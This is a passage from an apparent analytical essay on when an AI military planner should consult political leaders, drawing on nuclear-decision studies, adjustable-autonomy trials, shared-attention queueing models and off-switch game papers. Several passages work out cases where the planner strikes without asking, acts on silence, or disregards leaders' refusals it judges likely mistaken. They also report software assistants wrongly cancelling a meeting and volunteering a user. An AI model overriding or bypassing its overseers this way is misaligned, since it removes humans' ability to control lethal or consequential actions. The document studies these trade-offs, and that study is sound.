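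### Ways to give a president longer

Congress asked for the study by Chambers and colleagues to learn how a president could have more time to decide. The researchers, from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre, interviewed 33 experts and tried out their ideas in two table-top exercises. They acknowledge that many of their conclusions are subjective and that further research should hear more from former senior political leaders, who are best able to say what such a decision would be like.

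| Option | How it would relieve time pressure | Risk or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Watch for enemy preparations before any launch | Staff can start developing options earlier | Analysts may read too much into enemy movements |
| Improve missile-warning sensors | The alert comes sooner | The missiles' flight time limits the gain to seconds or minutes |
| Write a crisis handbook and train senior advisers | Advisers don't spend the window learning the procedure | Advisers are busy, and may rely too heavily on the one exercise they attended |
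| Make forces and communications better able to survive an attack | The president loses less by waiting | Mobile missiles are expensive and politically unpopular |
| Develop conventional weapons for some of the same targets | The president has an alternative to a nuclear strike | Rivals may expand their nuclear forces in response |
| Take missiles off alert | Nobody can launch them quickly | Each side may race to restore its missiles in a crisis, and crews lose practice |

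Chambers and colleagues thought that better procedures and better-prepared advisers would bring the most benefit with the fewest drawbacks. They rejected taking missiles off alert. Brown describes ways to do this, such as covering silos with several metres of soil or storing warheads separately, all of which give leaders plenty of time in peacetime. In a crisis, however, the time pressure could return, because each side would want to get its missiles ready again and might attack before the other had finished.

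Blair would go much further and eliminate both the silo-based missiles and the practice of launching on warning. Part of the disagreement is about how likely a false alarm is to lead to a launch. Chambers and colleagues point out that officials have caught every past false warning before it reached a president for a decision. Blair replies, in effect, that the record is getting worse, because over the past decade or so officials have several times notified presidents of an ambiguous threat in progress, which did not happen even in the closest calls of the Cold War. Both claims can be true, since a president can hear of a threat without having to decide whether to launch.

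Another proposal would change what the president can order. In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, Winnefeld (2019), a retired admiral who once commanded the North American air defence organisation NORAD, worries that a president might be unsure about a real attack and do nothing, or might respond to a false one. He suggests a delayed response that he calls "decide under attack". The president would give the order during the warning, but submarines, bombers already in the air and any surviving land-based missiles would carry it out a few hours later. If no warheads arrived, the president would cancel the order. If warheads arrived and killed the president, the response would still go ahead. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, argues for a posture of the same name.

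The danger is that the forces will launch if they hear nothing more from the president after the order. Winnefeld accepts that the plan would fail if a false warning led to an order and the president then died with no successor at hand or lost contact with the forces, but he considers the odds minuscule. This is persuasive if the false warning and the president's silence would have independent causes, but they may not, because he also says that a cyber attack could create a false warning, and the same attack might cut the president's communications.

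### Making it cheaper to wait

The planner on the coast has more freedom than a president under missile attack, because it can often do something useful while it waits. So far the numbers have assumed that it can strike the moment it decides to. Suppose instead that an aircraft needs five minutes to get within range of the battery, and that leaders take six minutes to reply. At p = 0.8, the choices look like this:

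- If the planner sends the aircraft and strikes without asking, this is worth 12.1, because the battery may leave during the flight.
- If it asks first and sends the aircraft only after a yes, the strike comes after 11 minutes and asking is worth 12.0.
- If it asks and sends the aircraft at the same time, with orders to stay out of enemy airspace until leaders reply, asking is worth 22.3.

Asking is much better than striking without asking if the planner starts the flight while it waits for an answer, but no better if it waits for the answer first. Even if an unwanted flight did 5 units of harm, the expected value of asking during the flight would fall by only 1, because there is a one-in-five chance that leaders don't want the flight.

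The enemy, as well as the planner, has to see the preparation as reversible. If radar crews on the coast see the aircraft and think an attack has begun, they may move the battery or fire it. Chambers and colleagues foresee the same problem when missiles are put back on alert. A planner could safely plot a route or draft the order, but sending aircraft near the coast may itself need leaders' approval.

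Better defences for the ships would also help, by limiting the damage the battery could do. Suppose they reduced the value of a wanted strike from 60 to 20. At p = 0.8, the planner would then hold rather than strike if it couldn't ask, and asking would be worthwhile if the answer came within about 14 minutes, up from 6.9. Chambers and colleagues make a similar case for nuclear forces that can survive an attack, because a president who loses less by waiting is under less pressure to launch.

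### Proposing an action instead of asking an open question

The wording of a question affects how long leaders take to answer it. They may need to debate if the planner asks how they rank the fleet against the mainland, but they can answer in a word if it proposes to strike the battery and asks them to approve or stop it. Suppose the open question takes six minutes and has an attention penalty of 4, while the proposal takes two minutes and has an attention penalty of 2. At p = 0.8 and with an immediate strike again available, the open question is worth 22.3 and the proposal 37.3.

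A planner could also act first and let leaders correct it. In that situation, REVOIR, the assistant from Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, compares two values:

value of asking = expected value of acting after the answer − cost of the question − cost of the answer

value of acting = expected value of the action now + expected value of acting again after a correction − cost of the correction

It asks only if the first is larger. In experiments on ambiguous questions, messages carried no penalty up to a certain number of words and a rising penalty beyond that, which favored short messages.

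For the frigate that leaders could call back, sailing first was worth 47 at p = 0.8 and asking first was worth 48. If each question takes attention worth 4 from leaders, the value of asking first falls to 44. If a correction takes the same attention, the value of sailing first falls only to 46.2, because leaders have to correct the planner only when it is wrong, which is one time in five. The planner should therefore sail first.

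This depends on leaders noticing the frigate in time to call it back. For the missile strike, the value of acting stays at 20 because leaders can't correct the strike afterward. They can only correct it while it is still a proposal.

### Ask, wait, then follow a default

A planner could propose a strike and carry it out after five minutes unless leaders stop it. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, studied such schedules, which they call transfer-of-control strategies. In the schedule they write as H(5)A, the agent asks the human, waits up to five minutes and then decides for itself.

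The researchers arrived at the idea after an embarrassing trial of software assistants that rescheduled meetings and found speakers for their research group in California. The first version learned which decisions to hand to its user, but then waited indefinitely for a reply while the user's colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided for itself. One assistant then wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting, and another volunteered its user for a presentation he was unwilling to give.

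The mistake was to use one time limit for every decision. Scerri and colleagues later calculated that H(5)A works well when the assistant's judgement is about as good as the user's, but very badly when the user's is ten times better. Their improved version accounted for the quality of each party's decision, the chance of a reply at each moment, the harm from waiting and the drawbacks of gaining more time. About ten people used the system from June to December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. This is good evidence that such schedules can work day to day, though postponing a meeting doesn't put lives at risk.

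In their model, the agent should take a decision back when the expected loss from waiting longer is greater than the loss from relying on its own judgement. For the battery at p = 0.8, a reply in the next minute would be worth 28 more than the planner's own guess. Waiting another minute loses about a tenth of the 20 it would get by striking, or 2. So the planner should keep waiting as long as the chance of a reply in the next minute is above 2/28, or about 7%.

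If that chance never changed, a deadline would make no sense. Scerri and colleagues prove more generally that if the harm from waiting doesn't accelerate and the chance of a reply stays constant, an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting until it gets a reply. Deadlines are useful because a reply usually becomes less likely as the silence goes on. Suppose there is an 80% chance that leaders are reachable, in which case they reply after two minutes on average, and a 20% chance that nobody will see the message. Assume too that silence is not evidence about their aims. The longer the silence lasts, the more likely it is that nobody is there. After about 6.4 minutes, the chance of a reply in the next minute falls below 7%, and the planner should strike.

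This schedule is worth 29.8, compared with 20 for striking at once. It also cuts the chance of an unwanted strike from 20% to about 2.5%. The exact deadline hardly matters, since a five-minute limit is worth 29.6. The choice of default matters more. At p = 0.6 the planner should hold if it hears nothing, so it can wait without a deadline until leaders reply or the battery leaves.

Scerri and colleagues' agents could also gain time, for example by postponing a meeting until the user answered. They found that this helps most when a reply is neither very likely nor very unlikely. The same is true for the battery. Suppose the planner could send a drone to follow it, which would raise the time it can expect to keep the battery in sight from ten minutes to 30. At p = 0.8, and before subtracting the cost of the drone, the extra time is worth 2.8 if leaders take one minute to reply on average, 12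 if they take ten, and nothing if they take 30. The planner hardly needs the extra time when leaders reply quickly, and it does just as well to strike at once when they reply very slowly.

A planner that repeatedly buys time may never decide. One early assistant delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because it ignored the nuisance to everyone else. The later version could not reschedule a meeting more than three times. A planner that keeps pulling the fleet back a few miles while it waits for an answer could make a similar mistake, and eventually the fleet would be too far away to do its job.

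Users could also forbid the assistants from acting alone in certain circumstances, such as the last five minutes before a meeting. Political leaders might want similar limits on an AI war planner, and might also grant it some authority in advance.

### Does speed force autonomy?

People who expect machines to take over decisions in war often argue that events will move too fast for anyone to ask a politician. Looking at why the time to decide is short in a given case helps test this argument.

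If a missile will hit a ship in 40 seconds, political leaders won't have time to decide whether to shoot it down. But their aims are seldom in doubt in such cases, since very few leaders would want the crew to let it hit. In the terms of the table, p is close to 1, so the planner would have little reason to ask even if it had all day. Speed is a stronger argument for autonomy when time is short and the leaders' aims are unclear, as with the battery, but guessing is also riskiest then.

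In a nuclear attack, the missiles' flight time is fixed, but the president has to hurry only if he wants to launch US silo-based missiles before they are hit. The Congressional Research Service notes that he could have delayed even in the Cold War, because bombers could leave their bases and submarines might survive. According to War on the Rocks, the United States adopted launch under attack in 1979, when it feared that a surprise attack would leave it unable to retaliate. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* argues that deterrence no longer requires a quick launch, because most US weapons are now on submarines that such an attack can't reach. The Council on Foreign Relations adds that a president doesn't have to launch on warning, and that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on doing so.

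Yet the procedure pushes presidents to hurry. Blair writes that a president could in theory take days or weeks to decide on retaliation, but that the military designed the procedure to produce a decision in minutes. He quotes Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who said that official policy assumed the country could absorb the first wave of an attack, but that commanders never accepted this in practice and built a system that pushed the president towards launching before it hit. Brown proposes that presidents tell the military to plan on holding its forces back for days or longer. Chambers and colleagues would keep the quick option because they think it makes an attack less likely, but they also stress that a president can always wait.

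An AI planner could create the same kind of pressure with its own schedule. If it plans to destroy the battery at 10:05 so that aircraft can pass at 10:10, leaders have a deadline of 10:05 only because the planner chose it. Delaying the aircraft until 10:30 might do very little harm. A planner that finds hundreds of targets an hour will also create hundreds of short windows, and the same few leaders will have to answer the questions that result. Before it tells them there is no time, it should work out what would be lost if the whole operation ran half an hour later.

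Fear of the enemy's speed is harder to judge. In an example from Chambers and colleagues that resembles the battery case, intelligence suggests that North Korea is about to move its nuclear missile launchers out of their base to places where they will be harder to find. US leaders might then feel they must strike soon or lose the chance. They could be right, but that judgment depends on an estimate of what the enemy will do. The battery calculation likewise assumes an average stay of ten minutes. If the true average is an hour, the planner at p = 0.8 can wait up to 42 minutes for a reply instead of 6.9. Another look at the battery's crew may therefore be the quickest way to find out whether there is time to ask.

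Each side's fears can also increase the other's. Brown cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who worried that US and Russian nuclear forces on alert, each ready to react to the other, formed a system with very little slack. Two fast planners could form a similar system, with each shortening its deadlines because the other might strike first. One side can't always solve this by slowing down unilaterally, as the argument about taking missiles off alert shows. Slowing down is safer for a side whose forces can survive the other's first move.

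Even when the window is real, more autonomy may not be the best response. Blair reports that in exercises and real incidents over the previous decade, including some with North Korea, word often failed to reach the president's key advisers in time, and sometimes none of them joined the call. Suppose the planner's leaders are similarly hard to reach and have only a 50% chance of seeing its message. At p = 0.8, the best schedule that ends in a strike is worth 21.8, and a rule that the planner must hold if it gets no answer is worth 16, so permission to strike on silence adds 5.8. If better communications raised the chance of reaching leaders to 80%, the hold rule would be worth 28, and permission to strike on silence would add only 1.8.

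## Sharing one overloaded leader among many questions

So far the planner has asked about one battery, and interrupting its leaders has carried a fixed penalty of 4. In a crisis, other operations will be waiting for the same leaders, so the penalty for a question will depend on what else needs their attention.

Suppose leaders are free in half of all minutes and settle one question in each free minute. A question at the front of the queue gets its answer after two minutes on average. Suppose five other operations are also waiting for answers, and each loses 2 a minute. If the battery's question goes first, the other five wait an average of two minutes longer and lose 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 in total. With one other operation waiting, the loss would be 4, as before.

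At p = 0.8, striking at once is worth 20. Putting the battery question first in the queue is worth 39.7 for the battery, a gain of 19.7, but the delay reduces the value of the other operations by 20. Putting it last delays no other operation, but the answer then takes 12 minutes on average and asking is worth only 15.3. No position in between is better, so the planner should strike without asking. If four other operations were waiting instead of five, it should ask.

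At p = 0.6 the planner would hold if it couldn't ask, so it can wait its turn. The question is worth 9.7 at the front of the queue and 11.5 at the back.

The result at p = 0.8 is uncomfortable because the planner may have caused the congestion itself. If it sends leaders many minor questions, they might not get to the one about the battery, and the planner's own calculation would then justify striking without asking.

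### How fast a queue grows

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* describes the general problem: people used to give computers commands, but with many agents running continuously they have to choose which ones to watch. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) therefore calls for clear rules on when an agent should stop and request human input. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, uses queueing theory to show why nobody can set those rules without knowing how many people will be there to respond. For a single reviewer, its formula reduces to

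average wait = (λ/μ) / (μ − λ)

where λ is the number of questions that arrive per hour and μ is the number the reviewer can answer per hour. Suppose leaders can answer 30 an hour. If 15 arrive, each waits two minutes on average before leaders turn to it. If 27 arrive, the wait is 18 minutes, and at 28.5 it is 38 minutes. At 30 or more, the queue grows without limit.

*SARC* lists four remedies for an overloaded queue: add reviewers, escalate fewer cases, prohibit the whole class of action, or refuse by default. A government can't add a second president. Refusing by default is meant to be safe, but for the battery it means holding, which leaves the ships exposed.

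A modern air campaign has far more targets than one person could review. The Pentagon counted 13,000 targets in 38 days of the Iran campaign, or about 342 a day. Spending two minutes on each would have taken the president more than 11 hours a day.

### Search, work or ask

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, work out what several agents should do when they share one person. Their running example is a manager whose agents each handle a purchase and each lack a specification, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. Every task has its own agent, one missing piece of information and some work that doesn't depend on it. Time passes in periods, and each period runs as follows:

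1. A central controller decides which questions to submit.
2. The controller learns whether the human is available, which happens with a fixed probability. If she is, she answers at most one question, and the controller chooses which.
3. Each agent searches the records, does a unit of other work, or waits. It can't search and work in the same period, but it can do either while its question is pending.
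4. An answer or a successful search supplies the missing information. If the search succeeds first, the controller withdraws the question.

A task is complete when the agent has the information it needs and has finished its other work. A war planner's records would be cabinet minutes, earlier orders and leaders' decisions in past crises. Its other work might be plotting an aircraft's route or checking who lives near a target.

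The controller tries to minimise the expected total of four costs:

| Cost in the model | When it arises | For a planner and its leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Each period that a task is unfinished | What an operation loses while it waits |
| Search | Each search of the records | Computing and analysts' time |
| Submission | Each question submitted | Interrupting leaders to tell them of it |
| Answer | Each question answered | The time leaders spend deciding |

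Attention cost, as used for the battery, covers the last two rows and the delay that one question causes to the others.

An agent in this model can never act on a guess, so the model fits the battery at p = 0.8 less well than it fits operations the planner would hold until it heard from leaders. The model also assumes that every period of delay is equally harmful and that no task ever expires, whereas a battery can drive away.

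### When to stop searching the record

Each failed search makes it less likely that the answer is in the records at all. Let r be the chance that the records contain it, and f the chance that one search finds it if they do. After k failures, the next search succeeds with probability

r f (1 − f)^k / (1 − r + r(1 − f)^k)

With r = 0.6 and f = 0.5, this is 30% for the first search, 21% for the second and about 4% for the fifth.

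Wang and colleagues prove that an agent with no other work left only needs to count its failures. It should search until the count reaches one threshold and then ask. While it waits for the human, it should go on searching until the count reaches another. The second threshold comes from comparing the cost of a search with what success would save. Searching while the human is busy is worthwhile as long as

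chance of success × (answer cost + delay cost per period ÷ chance the human is free) > search cost

In the example, the penalty is 1 for an answer, 1 for each period of delay and 0.1 for a search, and the human is free half the time. The term in brackets is then 3, so the agent should keep searching until the chance of success falls below about 3.3%, which happens after five failures.

The first threshold depends on the submission cost. If it is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once. At 3, it should ask after one failed search, at 8 after three, and at 60 after six. At 60, the agent searches longer before asking than it would after asking, because a successful search before asking also avoids interrupting the leader.

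When no other work can proceed and leaders are hard to interrupt, the planner should usually search the record before asking, provided the record looks promising. If the planner can reach a deputy whose job is to take such questions, it may do better to ask immediately and search while it waits.

### Why an agent with other work should ask sooner

Wang and colleagues show that an agent sometimes should not leave its question for later, even when it has plenty else to do. In their example, submitting a question, answering it and each period of delay each carry a penalty of 1, a search carries one of 0.1, and the human is free half the time. There is a 50% chance that the answer is in the records, and one search will show whether it is.

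If the agent has no other work, searching first has an average penalty of 3.10 and asking first has one of 3.30. With one unit of other work left, the penalties are 3.60 for searching first and 3.55 for asking first. Asking first becomes the better choice because the agent can do the other work while the human answers, whereas a search would take up that time. The chance that the human has to answer rises from 50% to 75%.

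In this example the extra work changes the best first move only if the chance that the records hold the answer is between 42% and 52.5%. With or without the extra work, the agent should ask first below that range and search first above it. The effect is broader when an agent can search repeatedly. In at least 88% of the settings that Wang and colleagues tested for this case, one more unit of work raised the expected number of human answers.

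A planner that still has to plot a route to the battery should therefore tend to ask leaders now and plot the route while it waits. It has another reason to ask early if many operations will need answers at about the same time. Suppose twelve operations each need nine periods of preparation, and leaders can answer one question per period. If the planner starts asking at once, the completion times add up to 114 periods. Wang and colleagues found that one version of their own method raised the total to 163 because it put off every question until preparation was nearly finished. The method compared questions two at a time, and leaders could have answered any two in time, so it didn't detect that leaders couldn't answer all twelve.

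### Withdrawing a question

In some systems, an agent stops looking for the answer itself once it asks. In the example with one unit of work left, asking at once would then have a cost of 4.00 and searching first a cost of 3.60, so the agent should search first. If it can keep searching after asking and withdraw the question, it should ask at once, at a cost of 3.55.

The option to withdraw raises the probability that the human answers from 0.50 to 0.75. This adds 0.25 in answer costs, and submission costs rise by 0.50 because the agent now always asks. But the task finishes after 1.75 periods on average instead of 2.5, which saves 0.75, and search costs fall by 0.05. The net saving is only 0.05, or a little over 1%. When agents could search repeatedly, the option to withdraw lowered the cost in every setting tested, by 1.9% to 6.6% on average. It also raised the number of answers in 19%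 to 40% of those settings.

The number of questions a planner asks is a poor measure of how well it uses its leaders' time, because a planner that asks more may be asking early enough for the answers to be useful.

The planner also has to keep checking whether each pending question still matters. If the battery drives out of reach, a drone shows that it is a decoy, or the prime minister announces that the mainland is off limits, the planner should remove the question before anyone reads it. Withdrawal carries no penalty in the model because it always happens before the human takes up the question. If real leaders have already started discussing a question, withdrawing it won't recover the time they have spent.

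### Which question goes first

A staff officer might give each question a score, based on its urgency and the chance of finding the answer elsewhere, and send leaders the one with the highest score. Wang and colleagues prove that no score computed one question at a time is always right. Their counterexample has three tasks, which could be three operations:

- Operation A loses 4 per period, and there is a 75% chance that a search of the records will settle its question.
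- Operation B loses 1 per period, and the chance is 10%.
- Operation C loses 0.5 per period, and only leaders can settle its question.

Leaders are always free here, one search is enough to show whether the answer is in the records, and the other costs are tiny. The expected total costs are:

| Operations waiting | Leaders answer A first | Leaders answer B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 |
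| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 |

When only A and B are waiting, leaders should take A, which is urgent, while the planner searches for an answer to B. The search will probably fail, but delaying B does little harm. Once C joins the queue, leaders should take B first while the planner searches for an answer to A. There is a 75% chance that the planner will find one, and leaders can then go straight to C. If they took A first, they would probably have to answer both B and C afterward, one after the other. A and B are the same in both cases, so scoring each question on its own would rank them the same way both times and give the wrong order in one case.

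This would rarely cause an officer with a good scoring rule to make a mistake. In 3,942 random sets of three tasks, adding the third task reversed the right order of the other two in 2.0% of cases and changed which question the human should answer first in only 0.8%.

### The price of shared attention

Suppose two operations can't proceed without an answer from leaders, who are free half the time. One operation loses 4 per period of delay and the other loses 1. If each had leaders to itself, each would wait two periods on average, and they would lose 8 and 2, or 10 in total. If they share leaders, the more urgent operation should go first, and it still loses 8. The other waits four periods on average and loses 4, so the total is 12.

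Sharing therefore adds an expected cost of 2. Wang and colleagues call this the pairwise price of shared attention. When neither operation has other work left and only leaders can settle the questions, it is

lower delay cost per period ÷ chance that leaders are free = 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2

If leaders took the two questions in the wrong order, the total would be 2 + 16 = 18, so in this case poor ordering would do more harm than sharing itself.

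Sharing leaders adds a loss for every pair of questions in the queue, and the number of pairs grows quickly. Ten such questions that each lose 1 per period would lose 20 in total if each had leaders to itself. Sharing adds another 90, because the ten questions form 45 pairs and each pair adds 2. An eleventh question would add 2 on its own and another 20 because of the ten already there. So a question that is well worth asking on a quiet day may not be worth asking in a crisis, when many others are waiting.

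### Tests of the method

Working out the best plan for many tasks takes too much computation because the possible combinations multiply. Wang and colleagues instead estimate future losses by adding up the loss for each task on its own and for each pair of tasks. In each period, their method picks the plan with the lowest sum of immediate and estimated future losses. They prove that when only the human can supply the missing information, the method's loss is at most twice that of the best possible plan.

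They tested it on 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each. It cost 0.07% more than the best possible plan on average, and 1.87% more at worst. Its average savings over three common rules were much larger:

| Rule | Average saving from the method |
|---|---|
| Always ask, most urgent first | 18.2% |
| Search once, then ask | 28.7% |
| Always ask, in random order | 30.6% |

Less than half of these savings come from accounting for the human's shared attention. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler policy that estimated each task's future cost as if no other task needed the human. The full method reduced cost by only 1.1% on average compared with this policy, but by 12.1% in simulations with 48 tasks. The simpler policy searches too little because it counts a search's benefit only to its own task and ignores that searching leaves the human free for other tasks. A planner with 48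 questions would need to account for the queue, though one with three could almost ignore it.

In a further test, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol carried out the purchasing tasks, four at a time. When the human was free a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, the method saved 11.2% compared with the simpler policy and used 3.0 questions per set instead of 4.0. The results varied widely across the ten sets, but the average was close to the 9.4% that the model predicts. A script that always gave the right answer stood in for the human, so the test doesn't show how a tired cabinet would perform.

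The method also needs a good estimate of how often the human is free. When Wang and colleagues set the estimate 20 percentage points too low, the simpler policy did slightly better than the full method, which was up to 10% worse than the best plan. A planner with too low an estimate of its leaders' availability could search through old minutes for answers they would have given if asked.

### Combining questions

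The human in the model answers one question at a time, and Wang and colleagues leave the common case of answering several together for future work. For a war planner, most of the possible time savings may come from grouping questions, because many of them will depend on the same aim.

Suppose the planner has found ten batteries along the coast, and each raises the choice between protecting the ships and keeping the war off the mainland. If leaders answer the ten questions one at a time, the tenth answer arrives after 20 minutes on average, and the tenth battery has only a 15% chance of still being there. If the planner combines the questions into one that leaders can answer in a single free minute, each battery has an 83% chance of still being there.

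Combining minor questions can also make them worth asking. For the frigate that leaders could call back, sailing first was worth 46.2 and asking first 44, after subtracting 4 for the attention each question or correction takes. If ten frigates face the same choice for the same reason, leaders can recall all ten with one correction, so sailing first is worth 469.2 in total. Asking once for all ten is worth 476, so the planner should ask.

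Grouping questions is risky because they may be less alike than they look. If one of the ten batteries stands next to a hospital, leaders who approve "strikes on coastal batteries" may not have approved that one. A list of specific proposals, with the unusual ones marked, would take longer to read than a general question about priorities, but it would reduce this risk by letting leaders approve nine strikes and set one aside.

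### What aides filter out

Wang and colleagues assume that answers are always correct and that the controller knows all the costs and probabilities. A leader answering the fortieth question of the day may be less reliable. In their model, every question also goes straight to the person who will answer it, but a message to a president or prime minister usually goes through aides.

Leaders could hardly manage without aides to filter their questions. If 27 questions an hour reach leaders who can answer 30, the average wait is 18 minutes. If aides settle a third of them, 18 an hour remain and the average wait falls to three minutes.

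*Crisis Leadership of the Bush Presidency* (’t Hart, Tindall and Brown, 2009) shows what can go wrong by comparing George W. Bush in two crises. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, most of his senior advisers were at work, the whole administration turned to one problem, and the national security adviser ran meetings so that Bush heard competing views. When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, several key officials were on holiday and much of the information had to come up through local, state and federal offices.

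The operations centre at the Department of Homeland Security kept playing down the flooding. Its director didn't know the particular danger to New Orleans, thought the reports described a normal hurricane, and hesitated to pass on any he considered alarmist. Michael Brown, who ran the federal emergency agency, tried and failed to reach the president. The aides with Bush could advise him on communications and tactics, but had no sources of their own. ’t Hart and colleagues write that Bush would have learned more from watching television. He became more active only after flying over the damage, seeing a compilation of news footage and meeting the city's exhausted mayor.

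Two cases can't isolate the effect of the advisers, and the hurricane differed in other ways. For example, Bush needed state governors to agree to federal troops. 't Hart and colleagues call their account provisional. Still, the operations centre's error is instructive because an official denied his superiors the chance to disagree simply by sorting an unusual event into a routine category, without anyone having to hide anything.

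Aides may also decide what reaches a leader based on their view of the leader. RSN's *The Aides Keeping the President in the Dark* quotes a Wall Street Journal report from the 2026 war with Iran. According to a senior official, aides who were getting minute-by-minute updates kept the president out of the room because they thought his impatience wouldn't help, and updated him at "meaningful moments". If a planner had sent the president a question then, it might well have reached only the aides.

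After a president cuts his national security staff, someone still has to choose what reaches him, because his time is as limited as before, and that person has fewer specialists to consult. ynet's *How Trump’s gutted White House war room shaped the Iran showdown* (2026) reports that a smaller National Security Council left fewer experts shaping policy on Iran and bypassed structured planning between agencies. Curlee's *The Purge* (2026) argues that removing career staff in 2025 broke the system that had coordinated US security policy since 1947, though Curlee used to work inside that system and is a party to the dispute.

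Filtering also changes what the planner should conclude from silence. Suppose aides know their leaders' minds fairly well and dislike bringing them proposals they will hate. They hold back the question about the battery 10% of the time if leaders put their ships first, and 60% of the time if leaders put the mainland first. Every question that gets through receives a prompt answer. A planner that started at p = 0.8 and hears nothing should then revise p to

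0.8 × 0.1 ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.4

At an estimate of 0.4, a strike has an expected value of −60, so the planner should hold off. If it had attributed the silence to a bad connection, it would have kept its estimate at 0.8 and struck.

Aides could prevent much of this by telling the planner whether leaders have seen each question, an aide is holding it back, or an aide has answered it. An aide's answer may be good evidence of what leaders want, but the planner shouldn't record it as the leaders' decision.

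A planner that decides which questions are worth its leaders' attention also filters what they see, and it has more questions to sort than any aide. It could repeat the operations centre's mistake by classing a new kind of problem as routine and never raising it. Staff could check for this by picking ten of its unasked questions at random each day and putting them to leaders, which would take 20 minutes at two minutes each.

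## When leaders know less than the planner or answer wrongly

Even when aides pass a question on to leaders, the leaders may answer it wrongly. Leaders in a crisis misread messages, confuse one proposal with another, and decide without seeing what the planner's sensors have detected. In this section, an answer is wrong if it differs from the one leaders would give if they had the relevant facts and time to think.

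### A leader who is wrong one time in ten

Suppose a hurried leader gives the wrong answer about the battery 10% of the time, whether she puts the ships or the mainland first. At p = 0.8, there is a 72% chance that she correctly approves the strike, which gains 60, and a 2% chance that she approves it by mistake, which loses 140. Asking is therefore worth 0.72 × 60 − 0.02 × 140 = 40.4. That is less than the 48 it would be worth with perfect answers, but about twice the 20 from striking at once.

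At p = 0.95, asking is worth 50.6 and striking at once is worth 50. The gain of 0.6 is smaller than the 4 subtracted for taking up leaders' attention. The planner should therefore strike without asking, though it would have asked if the leaders' answers were always correct.

A high enough error rate also means that a refusal wouldn't stop the planner. If ε is the chance of a wrong answer, Bayes' rule gives the planner's belief after a "no" at p = 0.95:

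P(ships first | "no") = 0.95ε / (0.95ε + 0.05(1 − ε))

After a "no", the planner should strike only if the probability that leaders want the strike is still above 0.7. With a 10% error rate, that probability is 0.68, so the planner holds. With a 12% error rate, it is 0.72, so the planner would strike whether leaders said "yes" or "no". The decision changes at an error rate of about 11% (exactly 7/64). Above that rate, a refusal is too likely to be a mistake to change the planner's decision, so the planner gains nothing by asking.

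| Probability that leaders put ships first (p) | Answer the planner would disregard | Error rate above which it would do so |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | "Yes" | 9.7% |
| 0.5 | "Yes" | 30% |
| 0.8 | "No" | 37% |
| 0.9 | "No" | 21% |
| 0.95 | "No" | 11% |
| 0.99 | "No" | 2.3% |

A planner that is fairly unsure can learn even from quite unreliable leaders, but one that is 99% sure would overrule leaders who are right 97% of the time.

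A second opinion helps if its errors are independent of the first's. At p = 0.95 and a 12% error rate, one leader's answer is worth nothing. But if the planner asks two leaders separately and holds only when both refuse, their answers are worth 4.6, before subtracting anything for the leaders' attention. If both leaders have read the same misleading summary, the second refusal adds much less.

Giving a leader more time to answer may also help, even though the battery could leave in the meantime. Suppose she can answer in one minute with a 20% error rate or in three minutes with a 5% error rate. At p = 0.8, the quick answer is worth 29.7 and the slower one 32.7, so the planner should not rush her.

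### Errors that shrink as the stakes rise

A fixed error rate treats all mistakes as equally likely. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their model, the human allows an action worth U to her with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

When β is zero, she never makes a mistake, which is the case their Theorem 1 covers. As β grows, her decisions become more random, approaching a 50/50 choice. If β is about 27 for the battery, leaders mistakenly stop a strike they want 10% of the time but allow one they don't want only 0.6% of the time, because the unwanted strike would do much more harm.

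For each state of the machine's beliefs there is a value of β beyond which it prefers not to wait. For the battery this boundary is about 164 at p = 0.8 and about 30 at p = 0.95. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive it for a machine whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the machine's own best guess is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

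Here π′(U) is how quickly the human's chance of allowing the action rises as the action gets better for her, and C is the event that she overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is what the machine gains because her decisions are linked to what she wants. The second is the machine's expected loss if she overruled it at random. If Δ is negative, the machine acts at once when μ is positive and stands down when μ is negative.

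The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

The β model describes slips of attention better than false beliefs. A president who wrongly thinks the battery is a decoy will refuse the strike however much is at stake, and may be very sure about it. Time pressure can also produce errors that have little to do with the stakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) mentions people who run out of time and choose at random, as chess players sometimes do.

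Benavoli and colleagues prove that a machine that is certain what an error-prone human wants should never defer to that human. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which a machine learned someone's tastes from 30 unreliable comparisons. The machine never deferred when it kept only a single best estimate of those tastes, but it sometimes deferred under each of three methods that tracked its uncertainty. Engineers who store leaders' aims as a single best guess could therefore accidentally remove a planner's reason to ask.

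### What leaders cannot see

Leaders can also reason correctly and still make the wrong decision, because they lack information the planner has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of the off-switch game in which the human and the machine share one goal and the human reasons perfectly, but each sees only part of the situation.

In one example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The machine writes code that suits either the old version or the new one, and only the machine knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

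| Human's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

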